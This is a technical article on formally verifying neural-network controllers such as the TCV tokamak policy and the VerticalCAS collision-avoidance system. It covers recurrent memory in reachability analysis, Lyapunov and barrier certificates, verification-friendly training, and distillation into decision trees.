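For a controller that already runs on the machine, testing it directly gives a tighter probability bound than fitting a conformant model. With 599 runs, a conformant model with six fitted sizes guarantees an expected coverage of 99 per cent. If the engineer instead records the worst error in 599 runs of the controller itself, the chance that the next run exceeds it is at most one in 600.

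The proof is more useful for a controller that has never run, or for a rare starting state that no test has reached, but the statistical guarantee doesn't cover these cases. A new controller steers the plant into different states, so its runs are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. The proof then depends on whether the fitted uncertainty is still wide enough, which depends on the physics. The inductances of TCV's coils don't change when a different network sets the voltages, so old data can still be used to estimate them. But the plasma's pressure and current profiles depend on its shape and history, and a new controller can change both.

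## Can tools handle controllers with memory?

Tools can handle controllers with very little memory. The most direct closed-loop result for a trained recurrent controller covers a network with eight memory units over four control steps. A memory the size of the one the TCV team used in training would hold 512 numbers, and a controller on TCV runs 10,000 steps per second.

### Why a controller needs to remember

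A network without memory computes each command from the latest measurements alone. That is enough if the measurements determine the state, but often they don't. On TCV, no sensor measures the plasma's resistance, and Degrave and colleagues hid it from the network in training. A controller with memory could estimate the resistance from the plasma's response to earlier commands, but one without memory needs a single strategy that works for every resistance in the training range.

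Delays are another reason to give a controller memory. If a command takes several steps to have an effect, the latest measurements don't reflect the commands already sent, so the controller may make the same correction twice. A controller that remembers its recent commands avoids this.

Memory also removes steady-state error, a constant offset from the target. Suppose a constant disturbance $d$ pushes on the plant from the two-neuron example:

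$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k + d.$$

With the memoryless controller $u = -0.7x$, the state settles at $x = 2d$ instead of zero. The controller reacts only to the present error, so it needs some error to produce the command that cancels the push. Now give it a running sum of past errors, called an integral term:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k + x_k, \qquad u_k = -0.7\,x_k - 0.1\,z_k.$$

The sum stops changing only when $x$ is zero. By then $z$ has reached $10d$, which produces exactly the command needed to cancel the push.

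The network that ran on TCV kept no running sum of past errors, and some quantities, such as the plasma's elongation, settled slightly off target. Degrave and colleagues suggested making the policy recurrent, so that it carries some numbers from one step to the next. They warned that such a policy might fit the simulator too closely and then fail on the machine.

They had already used recurrence in training. The critic, a second network that scores the policy's commands and never runs on the machine, had 256 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which are recurrent. With 718,337 parameters, it trained better policies than any feedforward critic they tried, including one with 3.4 million. The recurrent critic could infer unmeasured quantities and allow for delays, and training passed some of that knowledge to a policy with no memory.

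Tracey and colleagues also wanted to avoid overfitting the simulator, so they kept the network feedforward and computed their average of past errors in the plasma current outside it. If $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, the average follows

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{e_t - m_{t-1}}{t}.$$

In simulation, the shape errors were slightly larger with this average than without it. The experiments on TCV tested other changes. The method is easy to apply to the plasma's current because the measurements give the current's error directly. It is harder to apply to the plasma's shape, which has to be reconstructed from the magnetic measurements before its error can be averaged.

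### Memory becomes part of the state

Whatever the controller remembers affects what happens next, so it belongs to the state. If $h$ is the memory and $y$ the measurements, the controller is

$$h_{k+1} = g(h_k, y_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(h_k, y_k),$$

and the tool has to follow the pair $(x, h)$ instead of $x$ alone.

The table shows what different kinds of memory would add to the TCV problem. The last three rows are hypothetical because no controller with those kinds of memory has run on TCV.

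| Memory | Extra state variables | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the plasma current | 1 | the whole run |
| Ten stacked frames of measurements | 828 | 1 millisecond |
| Transformer that reads 16 frames | 1,380 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| LSTM layer with 256 units | 512 | no fixed limit |

Stacking gives the network the latest frame of measurements along with several past ones. Ten frames of 92 measurements make 920 inputs. The 828 from earlier steps are extra state, or all 920 if the newest frame is itself one step old, as in training. Each LSTM unit stores two numbers, a cell value and an output, so 256 units add 512 state variables.

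At 10,000 steps per second, the stack covers a surprisingly short time. Kumar, Fu and colleagues' walking robot uses a history of 50 steps, which is half a second at its control rate. Covering half a second on TCV would take 5,000 frames, or 460,000 inputs.

The problem is somewhat easier than these counts suggest. Engineers usually start a recurrent memory at zero, so it adds no width to the initial set, and its later contents depend only on the plant's starting state and the noise. A tool can therefore split the plant's initial set without splitting the memory. Stacking also involves only copying, which a zonotope can represent exactly.

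The tool has to keep track of how the controller's memory is related to the state of the plant. Suppose a network estimates a car's speed from two position readings taken a hundredth of a second apart. The car's position is uncertain by 10 centimetres either way, and its speed is at most 1 metre per second. The two readings differ by at most a centimetre, so the estimate lies between −1 and 1 metre per second. A tool that uses a box, which bounds each position separately, allows them to differ by 20 centimetres and gets a range of −20 to 20 metres per second.

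An integral term causes trouble even though it is a single number. With the controller above and no disturbance, $x$ and $z$ together shrink by about 23 per cent per step on average. Start with $x$ anywhere in $[-1, 1]$ and $z$ at zero, and after 50 steps $x$ is within 0.00001 of zero. If a tool puts $x$ and $z$ in a box after each step, their half-widths $r$ and $s$ follow

$$r_{k+1} = 0.5\,r_k + 0.1\,s_k, \qquad s_{k+1} = s_k + r_k.$$

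The second equation can only increase $s$. The box soon grows by about 15 per cent per step, and after 50 steps the computed range for $x$ is roughly ±236. Without the integral term, the same tool would have computed the exact factor of 0.5. CLIPPER begins by boxing the states after every step, so it would have to use its slower symbolic mode here. A zonotope handles this linear example exactly.

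Engineers who want a verifiable controller therefore have good reason to keep the memory linear and outside the network. Xing and colleagues designed their integral variant this way, adding the accumulated error to a learned policy that has no memory. The network is no harder to bound, and the tool has to track just one more state variable, which has a simple equation.

### Gated units and errors that stay

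An LSTM is harder to analyse, because the network learns what to store and for how long. Each unit has a cell value $c$ and an output $h$, which it updates by

$$c' = f\,c + i\,g, \qquad h' = o\,\tanh(c').$$

The three gates $f$, $i$ and $o$ are sigmoid functions, with values between 0 and 1, and $g$ is a tanh function. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old value is kept, $i$ sets how much of the new value $g$ enters the cell, and $o$ sets how much of the cell's value passes to the rest of the network. All four depend on the current measurements and on the previous outputs of every unit in the layer.

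A 256-unit layer contains 1,280 sigmoid and tanh functions and 768 products, and a tool has to bound them all at every step. Bounding the two factors of a product separately can give too wide a range. Suppose the gate is $i = \sigma(z)$ and the new value is $g = \tanh(z)$, with $z$ between −1 and 1. The gate then lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the new value between −0.76 and 0.76. Their product lies between −0.21 and 0.56, because the gate is small when the new value is strongly negative. Bounding the factors separately gives −0.56 to 0.56, which is about one and a half times as wide.

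A tool that keeps linear links does better. If $f = f_0 + \delta_f$ and $c = c_0 + \delta_c$, then

$$f c = f_0 c_0 + c_0\,\delta_f + f_0\,\delta_c + \delta_f\,\delta_c.$$

A zonotope can store the first three terms exactly and needs padding only for the last one, which is small when both ranges are narrow. But $\delta_f$ already contains padding from bounding the sigmoid, and the second term multiplies that padding by the stored value. If a cell holds exactly 5 and the tool can bound the forget gate only to within 0.02, the next cell value is uncertain by 0.1.

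The padding then stays in the cell for as long as the information does. To remember something for a tenth of a second on TCV, a cell needs a forget gate of about 0.999, which leaves about a third of the value after 1,000 steps. If the tool adds the same small error to the cell at each step, the total levels off only at about 1,000 times that error. Feedback from the plant may correct the memory, as it does with the integral term, but the tool benefits only if its bounds are tight enough to capture the correction. A short stack has an advantage because each frame drops out after ten steps along with its errors, which can then persist only through the plant.

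The output of an LSTM unit always lies between −1 and 1, so its error can't grow without limit as a plant's can. But once the computed range of every output has widened to −1 to 1, the ranges give no information about the memory, and the tool has to allow for almost any command.

Transformers that read a fixed number of past steps can't use anything older, just like controllers that take a stack of recent observations as input. They also multiply computed values together, which is what makes the vision transformers in VNN-COMP hard to verify. The humanoid robot's transformer has 1.4 million parameters, about 18 times as many as the largest of those vision transformers.

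### Recurrent networks, alone and in a loop

α,β-CROWN can propagate bounds through recurrent networks and transformers, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. Supporting an architecture doesn't guarantee useful bounds after hundreds of steps, however.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes three earlier approaches to verifying recurrent networks on their own, outside a control loop. Unrolling turns the recurrent network into a feedforward one, whose size grows quickly with the number of steps. Invariant inference looks for limits on the memory that hold throughout the run, and uses them to replace the recurrent network with a smaller feedforward one. For example, if the memory follows $m' = 0.9m + 0.1y$, with $y$ between −1 and 1, then a memory that starts between −1 and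 1 stays in that range. Invariant inference avoids the growth in size, but its approximation errors can accumulate until the verifier returns "unknown". The third approach pushes sets through the recurrent network one step at a time.

None of this settles what happens in a control loop, where the measurements depend on earlier commands and those commands depend on the memory. A tool therefore can't simply fix the range of inputs in advance.

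Zhang and Xu's method handles the loop and in principle computes the reachable sets exactly. It represents sets as hybrid zonotopes, in which linear equations tie the factors together and some factors can only be −1 or 1. Each undecided ReLU neuron adds a two-valued factor that indicates which side of the corner the neuron is on. The memory from the previous step and the new input share the same factors, so the method combines only memories and inputs that come from the same starting state.

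Zhang and Xu's main test uses two carts joined by springs and dampers. The system has four state variables and receives two forces, updated every 0.1 seconds. One recurrent network with four memory units models the carts, and another with eight imitates an existing controller. The carts' starting positions vary within a range of 0.5 and their starting speeds within a range of 0.25. Zhang and Xu computed the exact reachable sets for four steps, or 0.4 seconds. They also worked backwards from a small unsafe region to find the starting states that lead into it.

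The sets contained 3, 5, 6 and 9 two-valued factors after successive steps. If the number kept rising at this rate, it would pass 100 by step 50, and checking the set against an unsafe region could require searching more than $10^{30}$ combinations. To prevent this, users can limit the number of two-valued factors. The method then ranks all the undecided neurons by how much error a simpler bound would cause, treats the worst ones exactly and encloses the others in triangles. With a limit of two instead of nine, the computed sets for the carts were larger but still sound.

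This method is good for small ReLU networks, but it is far from being able to handle an LSTM that controls a tokamak. Zhang and Xu expect it to extend to other activation functions through approximations, but an LSTM would also need approximations for its gate products. The proof applies to the network that imitates the carts, so extending it to the carts themselves would require a bound on the imitation error.

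Zhang and Xu point out that most other research on recurrent networks in control loops concerns stability rather than reachable sets. Controllers that can't measure the full state have received less attention, even when they don't use a recurrent network. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) notes that earlier stability guarantees based on neural networks were mostly for controllers that measure every state variable.

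### VerticalCAS remembers one advisory

All the controllers in ARCH-COMP are feedforward networks, but the aircraft advisory benchmark, VerticalCAS, has a small memory outside its networks. The system stores the last advisory it gave the pilot, which is one of nine, from "clear of conflict" to the strongest climb or descent.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) explains that the previous advisory helps the system choose new alerts consistently. Without it, a tiny change in position might make the system tell a pilot to climb and then, a second later, to descend. The designers trained nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, instead of one network with the advisory as a fourth input, because a small network takes less time to run. Together the nine replaced a table of 36.4 million states, cut the storage from 1.22 GB to 103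 KB and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9 per cent of the time.

Each second, the controller uses the remembered advisory to select a network, and the new advisory goes to the pilot and into memory. The memory also affects the aircraft's motion, because the pilot doesn't accelerate if the advisory repeats and the climb rate already complies.

A tool can treat nine possible values one by one, but a set of states may lie across the border between two advisories. The tool then has to follow both, with a different network for each at the next step. The first network is known, so ten steps allow up to $9^9$, or about 387 million, sequences of networks. A tool could merge all the sets that have the same advisory and never follow more than nine, but merging adds padding.

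This hardly came up in the competition because the initial sets are narrow. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that only one advisory is possible, so it follows a single sequence. CORA and JuliaReach don't support switching between networks in discrete time, and Sasaki and colleagues report that both teams wrote special algorithms for this benchmark.

*Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) handles the switching directly. Its method first computes which advisories can follow from "clear of conflict" over a large region of states. This step rules out five of the nine networks and cuts the number of possible sequences to at most 262,144.

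*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a proof of which commands are safe indefinitely in which states, then checks that the networks choose only those commands, which avoids following sequences altogether. The tool can run this open-loop check separately for each previous advisory. It found a case in which the system told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then unsafely reversed this to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute.

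Splitting the problem into cases that way works because someone chose in advance what the system would remember and limited that memory to nine possible values. A trained LSTM's memory has no such predefined set of values. Even splitting the range of each of its 512 numbers in half would give about $10^{154}$ cases.

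## Can a safety certificate replace step-by-step reachability?

A certificate can replace reachability for small systems (up to eight variables in the results below), provided engineers train the controller and the certificate together. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If a tool can show that this number changes in the right way over one control step, from every state in a region, the guarantee holds for all time, so 10,000 steps are no harder to cover than ten.

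### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician who introduced the idea in 1892, works like a measure of energy that runs down as the plant settles. Let $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ be the state one control step after $x$. A function $V$ proves that the plant settles at a target state $x^*$ if, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

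For the system $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$, the function $V(x) = x^2$ becomes $0.25\,x^2$ after one step, so the third condition holds with $\kappa = 0.75$. Repeating the step $k$ times gives $V(x_k) \le 0.25^k\, V(x_0)$ for every $k$.

For most plants the third condition holds only near the target, so the proof also has to show that the plant stays in the region where it holds. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* does this with a box $B$ around the target and the set

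$$S = \{x \in B : V(x) < \rho\}.$$

Suppose that from every state in $S$, $V$ falls and the next state is still in $B$. Then $V$ is still below $\rho$ at the next state, so that state is also in $S$, and the same argument applies to every later step. Every run that starts in $S$ therefore stays there and converges to the target.

### Barrier functions

Convergence is often more than a specification asks for. A barrier function $h$ proves only that the plant never leaves a safe set, the states with $h(x) \ge 0$. For a plant that moves continuously, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the condition as

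$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0,$$

for some $\alpha > 0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. At the edge of the safe set $h$ is zero, so it can't fall any further. The discrete-time version is $h(g(x)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$, with $\alpha$ at most 1.

The specification itself rarely works as $h$. In the distance-keeping benchmark, a car that is exactly at the required distance, still closing the gap and not yet braking will break the specification whatever the network commands, because its acceleration lags behind the command. A valid $h$ must be negative at such states too, so it must depend on the closing speed and the acceleration.

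### Why one step is easier to check

In the two-neuron example, a tool that stored boxes and did not track how the command depends on the state computed a range that grew by a factor of 1.9 per step. The same tool can prove the Lyapunov condition for $V(x) = x^2$. If the state lies in a piece $[a, b]$ with $a > 0$, the command lies between $-0.7b$ and $-0.7a$, so the next state lies between $1.2a - 0.7b$ and $1.2b - 0.7a$. With $b = 1.4a$, the next state lies between $0.22a$ and $0.98a$, so $V$ falls by at least 3.9 per cent from every state in the piece.

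Twenty-one such pieces cover the range from 0.001 to 1, and their mirror images cover the negative side. No box that contains zero passes the check, but a state within 0.001 of zero is still within 0.0019 of zero after the next step. Checking these 42 pieces therefore proves that the state comes within 0.0019 of zero and stays there forever. With reachability, this tool needed more than 600 pieces just to show that the state was back within $[-1, 1]$ after ten steps. The certificate check needs fewer because every piece starts with exact limits, so errors can't build up from step to step.

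The simplified model of TCV's vertical instability takes about 350 pieces, which would cover any number of steps.

The check is also an open-loop problem. It contains one copy of the controller, one step of the plant and two copies of $V$, whereas unrolling one second of the TCV loop produces 10,000 copies of the controller. The methods α,β-CROWN uses on image classifiers therefore apply directly.

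The target needs special treatment because $V$ and its decrease both vanish there, so even a tiny approximation error spoils the comparison between them. For discrete time, Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. In one of their examples, $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, which guarantees only that $V$ eventually falls to about $\varepsilon/\kappa = 10^{-5}$. For continuous time, they exclude a small set around the target and prove that every run enters it.

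### Training the controller and certificate together

Someone has to find $V$, and for a neural controller nobody can usually write it down. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* searches for the two together:

1. Start with a controller and a candidate $V$ that meets the first two conditions by design. One choice is $V(x) = |\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)| + \lVert(\epsilon I + R^{\top}R)(x - x^*)\rVert_1$, where $\phi$ is a network, $R$ is a trained matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The second term is positive everywhere except at the target.
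2. Look for states that violate the third condition, by starting from many random states and following the gradient towards larger violations.
3. Add these states to the training data and adjust the controller and $V$ to remove the violations.
4. When the search stops finding violations, give the condition to α,β-CROWN to prove over the whole box.

Training also has to reward a large $S$. Otherwise it can satisfy the condition by making $S$ almost empty.

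Earlier methods often used slow exact solvers in the second step. The gradient search cannot provide a proof, but it guided training well enough that the slow proof could be left until the end.

Another change made more difference for the harder systems. Verifiers accept boxes as input, but $S$ usually has a curved edge. Earlier methods therefore required $V$ to fall everywhere in $B$ and then took the largest level set of $V$ that fitted inside. Under the newer condition, each state in $B$ must either have $V(x) \ge \rho$, which puts it outside $S$, or lead to a next state inside $B$ with a lower $V$. For a simple two-dimensional plant on a square, the old method certifies the inscribed circle, 79 per cent of the area, and the new one certifies the whole square. For a planar quadrotor, the gradient search always found violations of the old requirement, probably because the box contained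 states that the controller could not bring back.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on proven bounds as well as individual violations. They divide the box into subregions, compute the worst violation that the verifier can't rule out in each one, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They split any subregions that still fail. By the end of training, at least 94 per cent of the subregions needed no further splitting, and the final verification starts from the existing subregions instead of the whole box.

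### How large are the certified systems?

The table compares Shi and colleagues' results with those of the 2024 method described above. Each share is the estimated volume of $S$ divided by the volume of the box.

| System | Variables | 2024 method: share certified | Time | Shi and colleagues: share certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 42% | 33 s | 88% | 1.8 s |
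| Vehicle following a path, wide steering limit | 2 | 51% | 39 s | 58% | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 27% | 94 s | 52% | 5.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | – | 8.4% | 2.7 s |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 0.9% | 16 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.06% | 1.1 h | 1.0% | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor with laser sensor | 8 | 0.0007% | 8.9 h | 0.11% | 0.8 h |

All the networks are simple feedforward networks. Training the largest system took two hours. Its verification, when run without the list of subregions from training, had not finished after 12 hours.

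The small shares are less worrying than they seem, because volume shrinks quickly in high dimensions. In eight dimensions, 0.11 per cent of the volume is equivalent to a box with 43 per cent of the original width in each dimension. Even an ellipsoid that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 per cent of it. But the boxes themselves can be small. For the quadrotor with the laser sensor, the height varies by at most 10 cm either way.

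The planar quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, so it has half as many state variables as the ARCH-COMP quadrotor. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) had already verified a controller for such an aircraft, but the proof used a learned neural-network model in place of the aircraft's equations of motion. In 10,000 simulations with the original equations, a standard linear controller succeeded from 8,078 starting states, and the verified controller succeeded from all of those. This is good evidence that the learned model was accurate, though the proof covers only that model.

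An earlier method based on mixed-integer solvers had produced a "verified" controller for the take-off aircraft, but its verifier had skipped parts of the box. After the team behind the 2024 method corrected the verifier, training no longer succeeded, so the earlier result had to be withdrawn from the comparison.

### Learning an observer as well

The pendulum with only its angle measured and the quadrotor with the laser sensor are the most relevant cases for real machines, because their controllers can't see the whole state. The quadrotor receives six distances from a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres. A second network, the observer, helps to estimate the state $\hat x$:

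$$\hat x_{k+1} = f(\hat x_k, u_k) + \phi_{\text{obs}}(\hat x_k,\, y_k - h(\hat x_k)) - \phi_{\text{obs}}(\hat x_k,\, 0).$$

Here $h$ is the sensor equation, not a barrier function. The first term predicts the next state from the plant's equations, and the other two correct the prediction based on the difference between the actual and expected sensor readings. If the estimate is exactly right, the correction is zero and the next estimate is right too.

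The state estimate is a form of memory, so the certificate has to cover it. $V$ becomes a function of both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables, from four to eight for the quadrotor. The proof then covers a controller with memory for all time, whereas Zhang and Xu's exact reachable sets for a recurrent controller covered four steps.

These proofs assume noiseless sensors and a perfect plant model, with uncertainty only in the starting state and the first estimate. The observer must also evaluate the plant's equations at every control step. On TCV it would have to do this within 50 microseconds, which is far too short for the FGE simulator, so it would need a much simpler model.

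### Certificates in VNN-COMP

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test how well general-purpose verifiers handle certificates. The lsnc benchmark uses a controller and Lyapunov function $V$ for the planar quadrotor, both trained with Shi and colleagues' method, and a small ReLU network that models the plant. Each problem requires a proof over a ring of states where $V$ lies between two random values. According to Ladner and colleagues, the network has just 275 parameters and six inputs.

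α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, in an average time limit of about 27 seconds. No other tool proved a single one. PyRAT verified 15 of the 18 problems for the VGG16 image classifier but none of the 68 here. Covering a wide region in six dimensions can clearly be harder than handling a huge network near one image. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so its own success is unsurprising, but Vibecheck comes from a different group.

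The cersyve benchmark tests safety certificates over an entire bounded state space with two to six dimensions. The verifier must show that every state the certificate classes as safe meets the safety constraint, and that the plant can't leave this set. The networks, which include the controller and the plant, have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 problems, while PyRAT and CORA missed one each. Half the problems had counterexamples. These were probably the ones with pre-trained certificates, since each certificate comes in a pre-trained and a fine-tuned version.

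The tools are still improving on these problems. In 2025, α,β-CROWN's developers told Kaulen and colleagues that a new way of discarding parts of the state space had cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

### Certificates and reachability on similar plants

Li and colleagues explain how to use α,β-CROWN for both methods but do not compare them on the same controller. Published times for the cart and pole allow a rough comparison. In ARCH-COMP, CORA took 227 seconds to verify a controller over 500 steps from a reduced initial set. Shi and colleagues certified their own controller for all time in 2.7 seconds, or in 68 seconds without the subregions from training.

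The comparison is skewed in the certificate's favour because Shi and colleagues trained their controller to be easy to verify, whereas CORA had to verify the competition's controller as it was. The competition also sets a deadline for centring the cart, and a Lyapunov function can prove that the cart meets it only if the function's guaranteed rate of decrease is fast enough. At the proven rate, the system in the 42-piece example could take more than 300 steps to get within about 0.001 of zero, but it actually takes ten.

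Shi and colleagues also model their plants in discrete time, so their proofs don't cover what happens between steps. The continuous-time conditions do cover it, but they assume that the command varies continuously. The same assumption reversed immrax's result on the single pendulum.

### The cost of covering a whole region

Reachability follows only the states the plant can visit from its initial set. A certificate must hold everywhere in $S$, including at combinations of variables that no run would produce, and the volume to check grows quickly with dimension. In the final verification, α,β-CROWN processed about 18,000 subregions for the cart and pole, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor with the laser sensor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that high dimension may be a fundamental obstacle.

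TCV has at least 20 state variables. Splitting each into 350 pieces, as in the one-dimensional plasma example, would give about $10^{51}$ pieces in total. A good tool would need far fewer because it tracks how the command depends on the state. Near a fixed plasma shape, the plant and the network may both be nearly linear, so a quadratic $V$ might pass the check with little splitting, even in 100 dimensions. That would certify only small deviations from that shape, and it would still need a plant model with a bounded error.

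Noise adds more inputs. Li and colleagues allow a disturbance $w$ to raise $V$ by at most $\nu$ per step:

$$V(f(x, \pi(x), w)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) + \nu.$$

If $V$ starts at or below $\rho$, its next value is at most $(1-\kappa)\rho + \nu$, which does not exceed $\rho$ if $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. The tool has to check this for every combination of state and disturbance, and TCV's sensors would add 92 noise variables.

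The TCV network's unusual layers should be less of a problem. α,β-CROWN supports means, square roots and divisions, which are enough to build LayerNorm. It also supports exponentials and minimums, so it could treat the other activation function as

$$\text{ELU}(z) = \text{ReLU}(z) + \min(e^z, 1) - 1,$$

although bounding the parts separately may give looser limits than a purpose-made rule.

### Policies that already exist

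All the controllers in the table were trained together with their certificates. Finding a certificate for a finished policy is harder, even if the policy works well. If its runs converge to the target quickly enough, the sum of squared distances from the target over the current step and all future steps is a Lyapunov function, because it falls with each step. For $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$ this sum is $4x^2/3$. For a real plant, though, computing it means simulating the whole future from every state, and a network small enough to verify may not match it closely. If training then fails to find a certificate, engineers can't tell whether the policy is unsafe or the search was too weak.

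Under the TCV policy, some quantities settle slightly off target, so no Lyapunov function centred on the target can exist. The controllers in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* avoid such an offset by subtracting the network's own output at the target and adding the command that holds the plant there. For the existing TCV policy, engineers would have to find the state where each plasma actually settles and centre the function there, or use a barrier function to show only that the current and shape stay within their limits.

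## Can a policy be retrained or compressed until tools can check it?

Retraining and compression have both worked, but only on simulated systems, and the closed-loop proofs below cover systems with at most five state variables. Engineers can retrain a network so that tools can bound it more tightly, or copy its behaviour into a simpler form such as a decision tree. The proof then applies to the new policy, so they normally have to deploy that one.

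### Training on sets of states

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a policy for good commands, whether or not a verification tool can bound them. Two networks can compute the same function, yet one can be much harder to verify than the other. One example uses the same plant as before, $x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k$, and two networks that each have two neurons computing $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and two computing $\text{ReLU}(-x)$.

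| Network | Weights on $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | Weights on $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ | Command | Slack in the command | Growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.35, −0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 | $-0.7x$ | $\pm 0.35r$ | 0.85 |
| B | −5.7, 5 | 5.7, −5 | $-0.7x$ | $\pm 5.35r$ | 5.85 |

With the parallel-line bound, each neuron adds an uncertainty of $r/4$ times the size of its weight. B's large weights cancel in the command, but their uncertainties add up. A tool could merge exact duplicates like these, but neurons in a trained network usually cancel only approximately. A reward that depends only on the commands can't be higher for A than for B.

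Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for this uncertainty. At each training step, their method surrounds the current state $s$ with a small box of half-width $\varepsilon$ and passes the box through the network as a zonotope. The result is a set of commands with centre $c$ and width $d$. The simulator receives only $c$, as in ordinary training. For a controller with one command, training then in effect maximises

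$$Q(s, c) - \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\ln d,$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that always issued the same command would have $d = 0$ and control nothing, so $\eta$ can't be too large.

In tests on small systems, tools could verify networks produced by set-based training with up to nine times as much uncertainty in the state as ordinary ones. Networks trained against simulated attacks were no easier to verify than ordinary ones, although they resisted the attacks they had trained on. The faster version of set-based training took less than twice as long as ordinary training. It also made the policies more cautious, and a simulated quadrotor that could only move up and down reached its target height more slowly.

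DiffReach and the methods that train a controller together with its certificate follow the same idea.

### Two networks of the same size

ARCH-COMP's two navigation controllers test this directly, because they differ only in their training. One had ordinary training and the other had set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues give these times:

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
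| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | not reported | 33 s |

CORA verified the set-trained network 180 times faster than the other one, for which it had to split the initial set repeatedly. In a similar comparison by Wendl and colleagues, a fifth tool, NNV, could verify only the set-trained network, which took 32 minutes.

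Parameter count therefore can't predict verification time even to within a factor of a hundred. The TCV controller has 13 times as many parameters as the largest controller with a full proof, but its size may matter less than how sharply its commands respond to small changes in the measurements. However, this evidence comes from only one pair of networks on one task. The two networks also steer differently, so we can't tell from the times how much of the gain comes from gentler steering and how much from weights that are easier to bound.

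Set-based training doesn't guarantee that a proof will succeed, so engineers still have to run the verifier afterwards. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Wendl and colleagues could only show that the network resisted attacks better, because no tool could handle the robot's dynamics.

### Copying a policy into a simpler form

Distillation trains a simpler policy, the student, to imitate one that already works, the teacher. The obvious method is to record the teacher's states and commands and fit the student to them. But the student's small mistakes lead it into states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow.

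The DAgger algorithm (short for dataset aggregation) corrects this by repeating three steps. The student controls the system, the teacher records the command it would have issued in each state the student reaches, and the student trains on all the data collected so far.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted this method to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state a weight of

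$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

which is the difference between the reward the teacher expects and the reward after the worst possible command. If a pole is upright and still, a wrong push hardly matters, so the tree can afford to be wrong there. If the pole is about to fall, the weight is large. VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even these are not the best available trade-off between size and performance.

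According to Bastani and colleagues, engineers don't train the small policy from the start because large networks are easier to train, even when a simpler policy could represent the same behaviour.

### When a proof about the copy covers the original

Suppose a tool has proved the student $\hat\pi$ safe, and the teacher $\pi$ never differs from it by more than $\delta$ at any state in the region. The teacher's control loop is then the student's loop with a disturbance:

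$$x' = f(x,\ \hat\pi(x) + e), \qquad |e| \le \delta.$$

A proof that allows for every such $e$ also holds for the teacher. Even a small $\delta$ can matter. In the simplified model of TCV's vertical instability, the error shrinks by only 5% per step, so a constant disturbance of $\delta$ builds up to $20\delta$.

Finding $\delta$ is difficult because it requires bounding the large network over the whole region, which distillation was meant to avoid. Tests on samples can't replace this bound. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees that take 50 inputs and have about 1,800 decision nodes at depth 15, or 4,200 at depth 20. It measures how often tree and network agree on 20,000 recorded decisions. Even perfect agreement on 20,000 independent samples would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a disagreement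 rate of 0.015 per cent. At TCV's control rate, that would be 1.5 disagreements per second. If the student chooses from a short list of commands, each disagreement can also be large.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids the problem by converting networks into exactly equivalent trees, so a proof about the tree is also a proof about the network. The conversion works for ReLU networks because they are linear on each of a finite number of regions, though that number can be enormous. The TCV controller's tanh and ELU activation functions are curved, so no finite tree of linear pieces can match the controller exactly.

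In most cases, then, engineers have to deploy the student and keep the teacher only for training.

### Decision trees

A typical decision tree compares one measurement at a time with a threshold and ends in a leaf that holds a fixed command. Each leaf covers a box of states, and within that box the tool can use the exact command instead of computing bounds on neurons.

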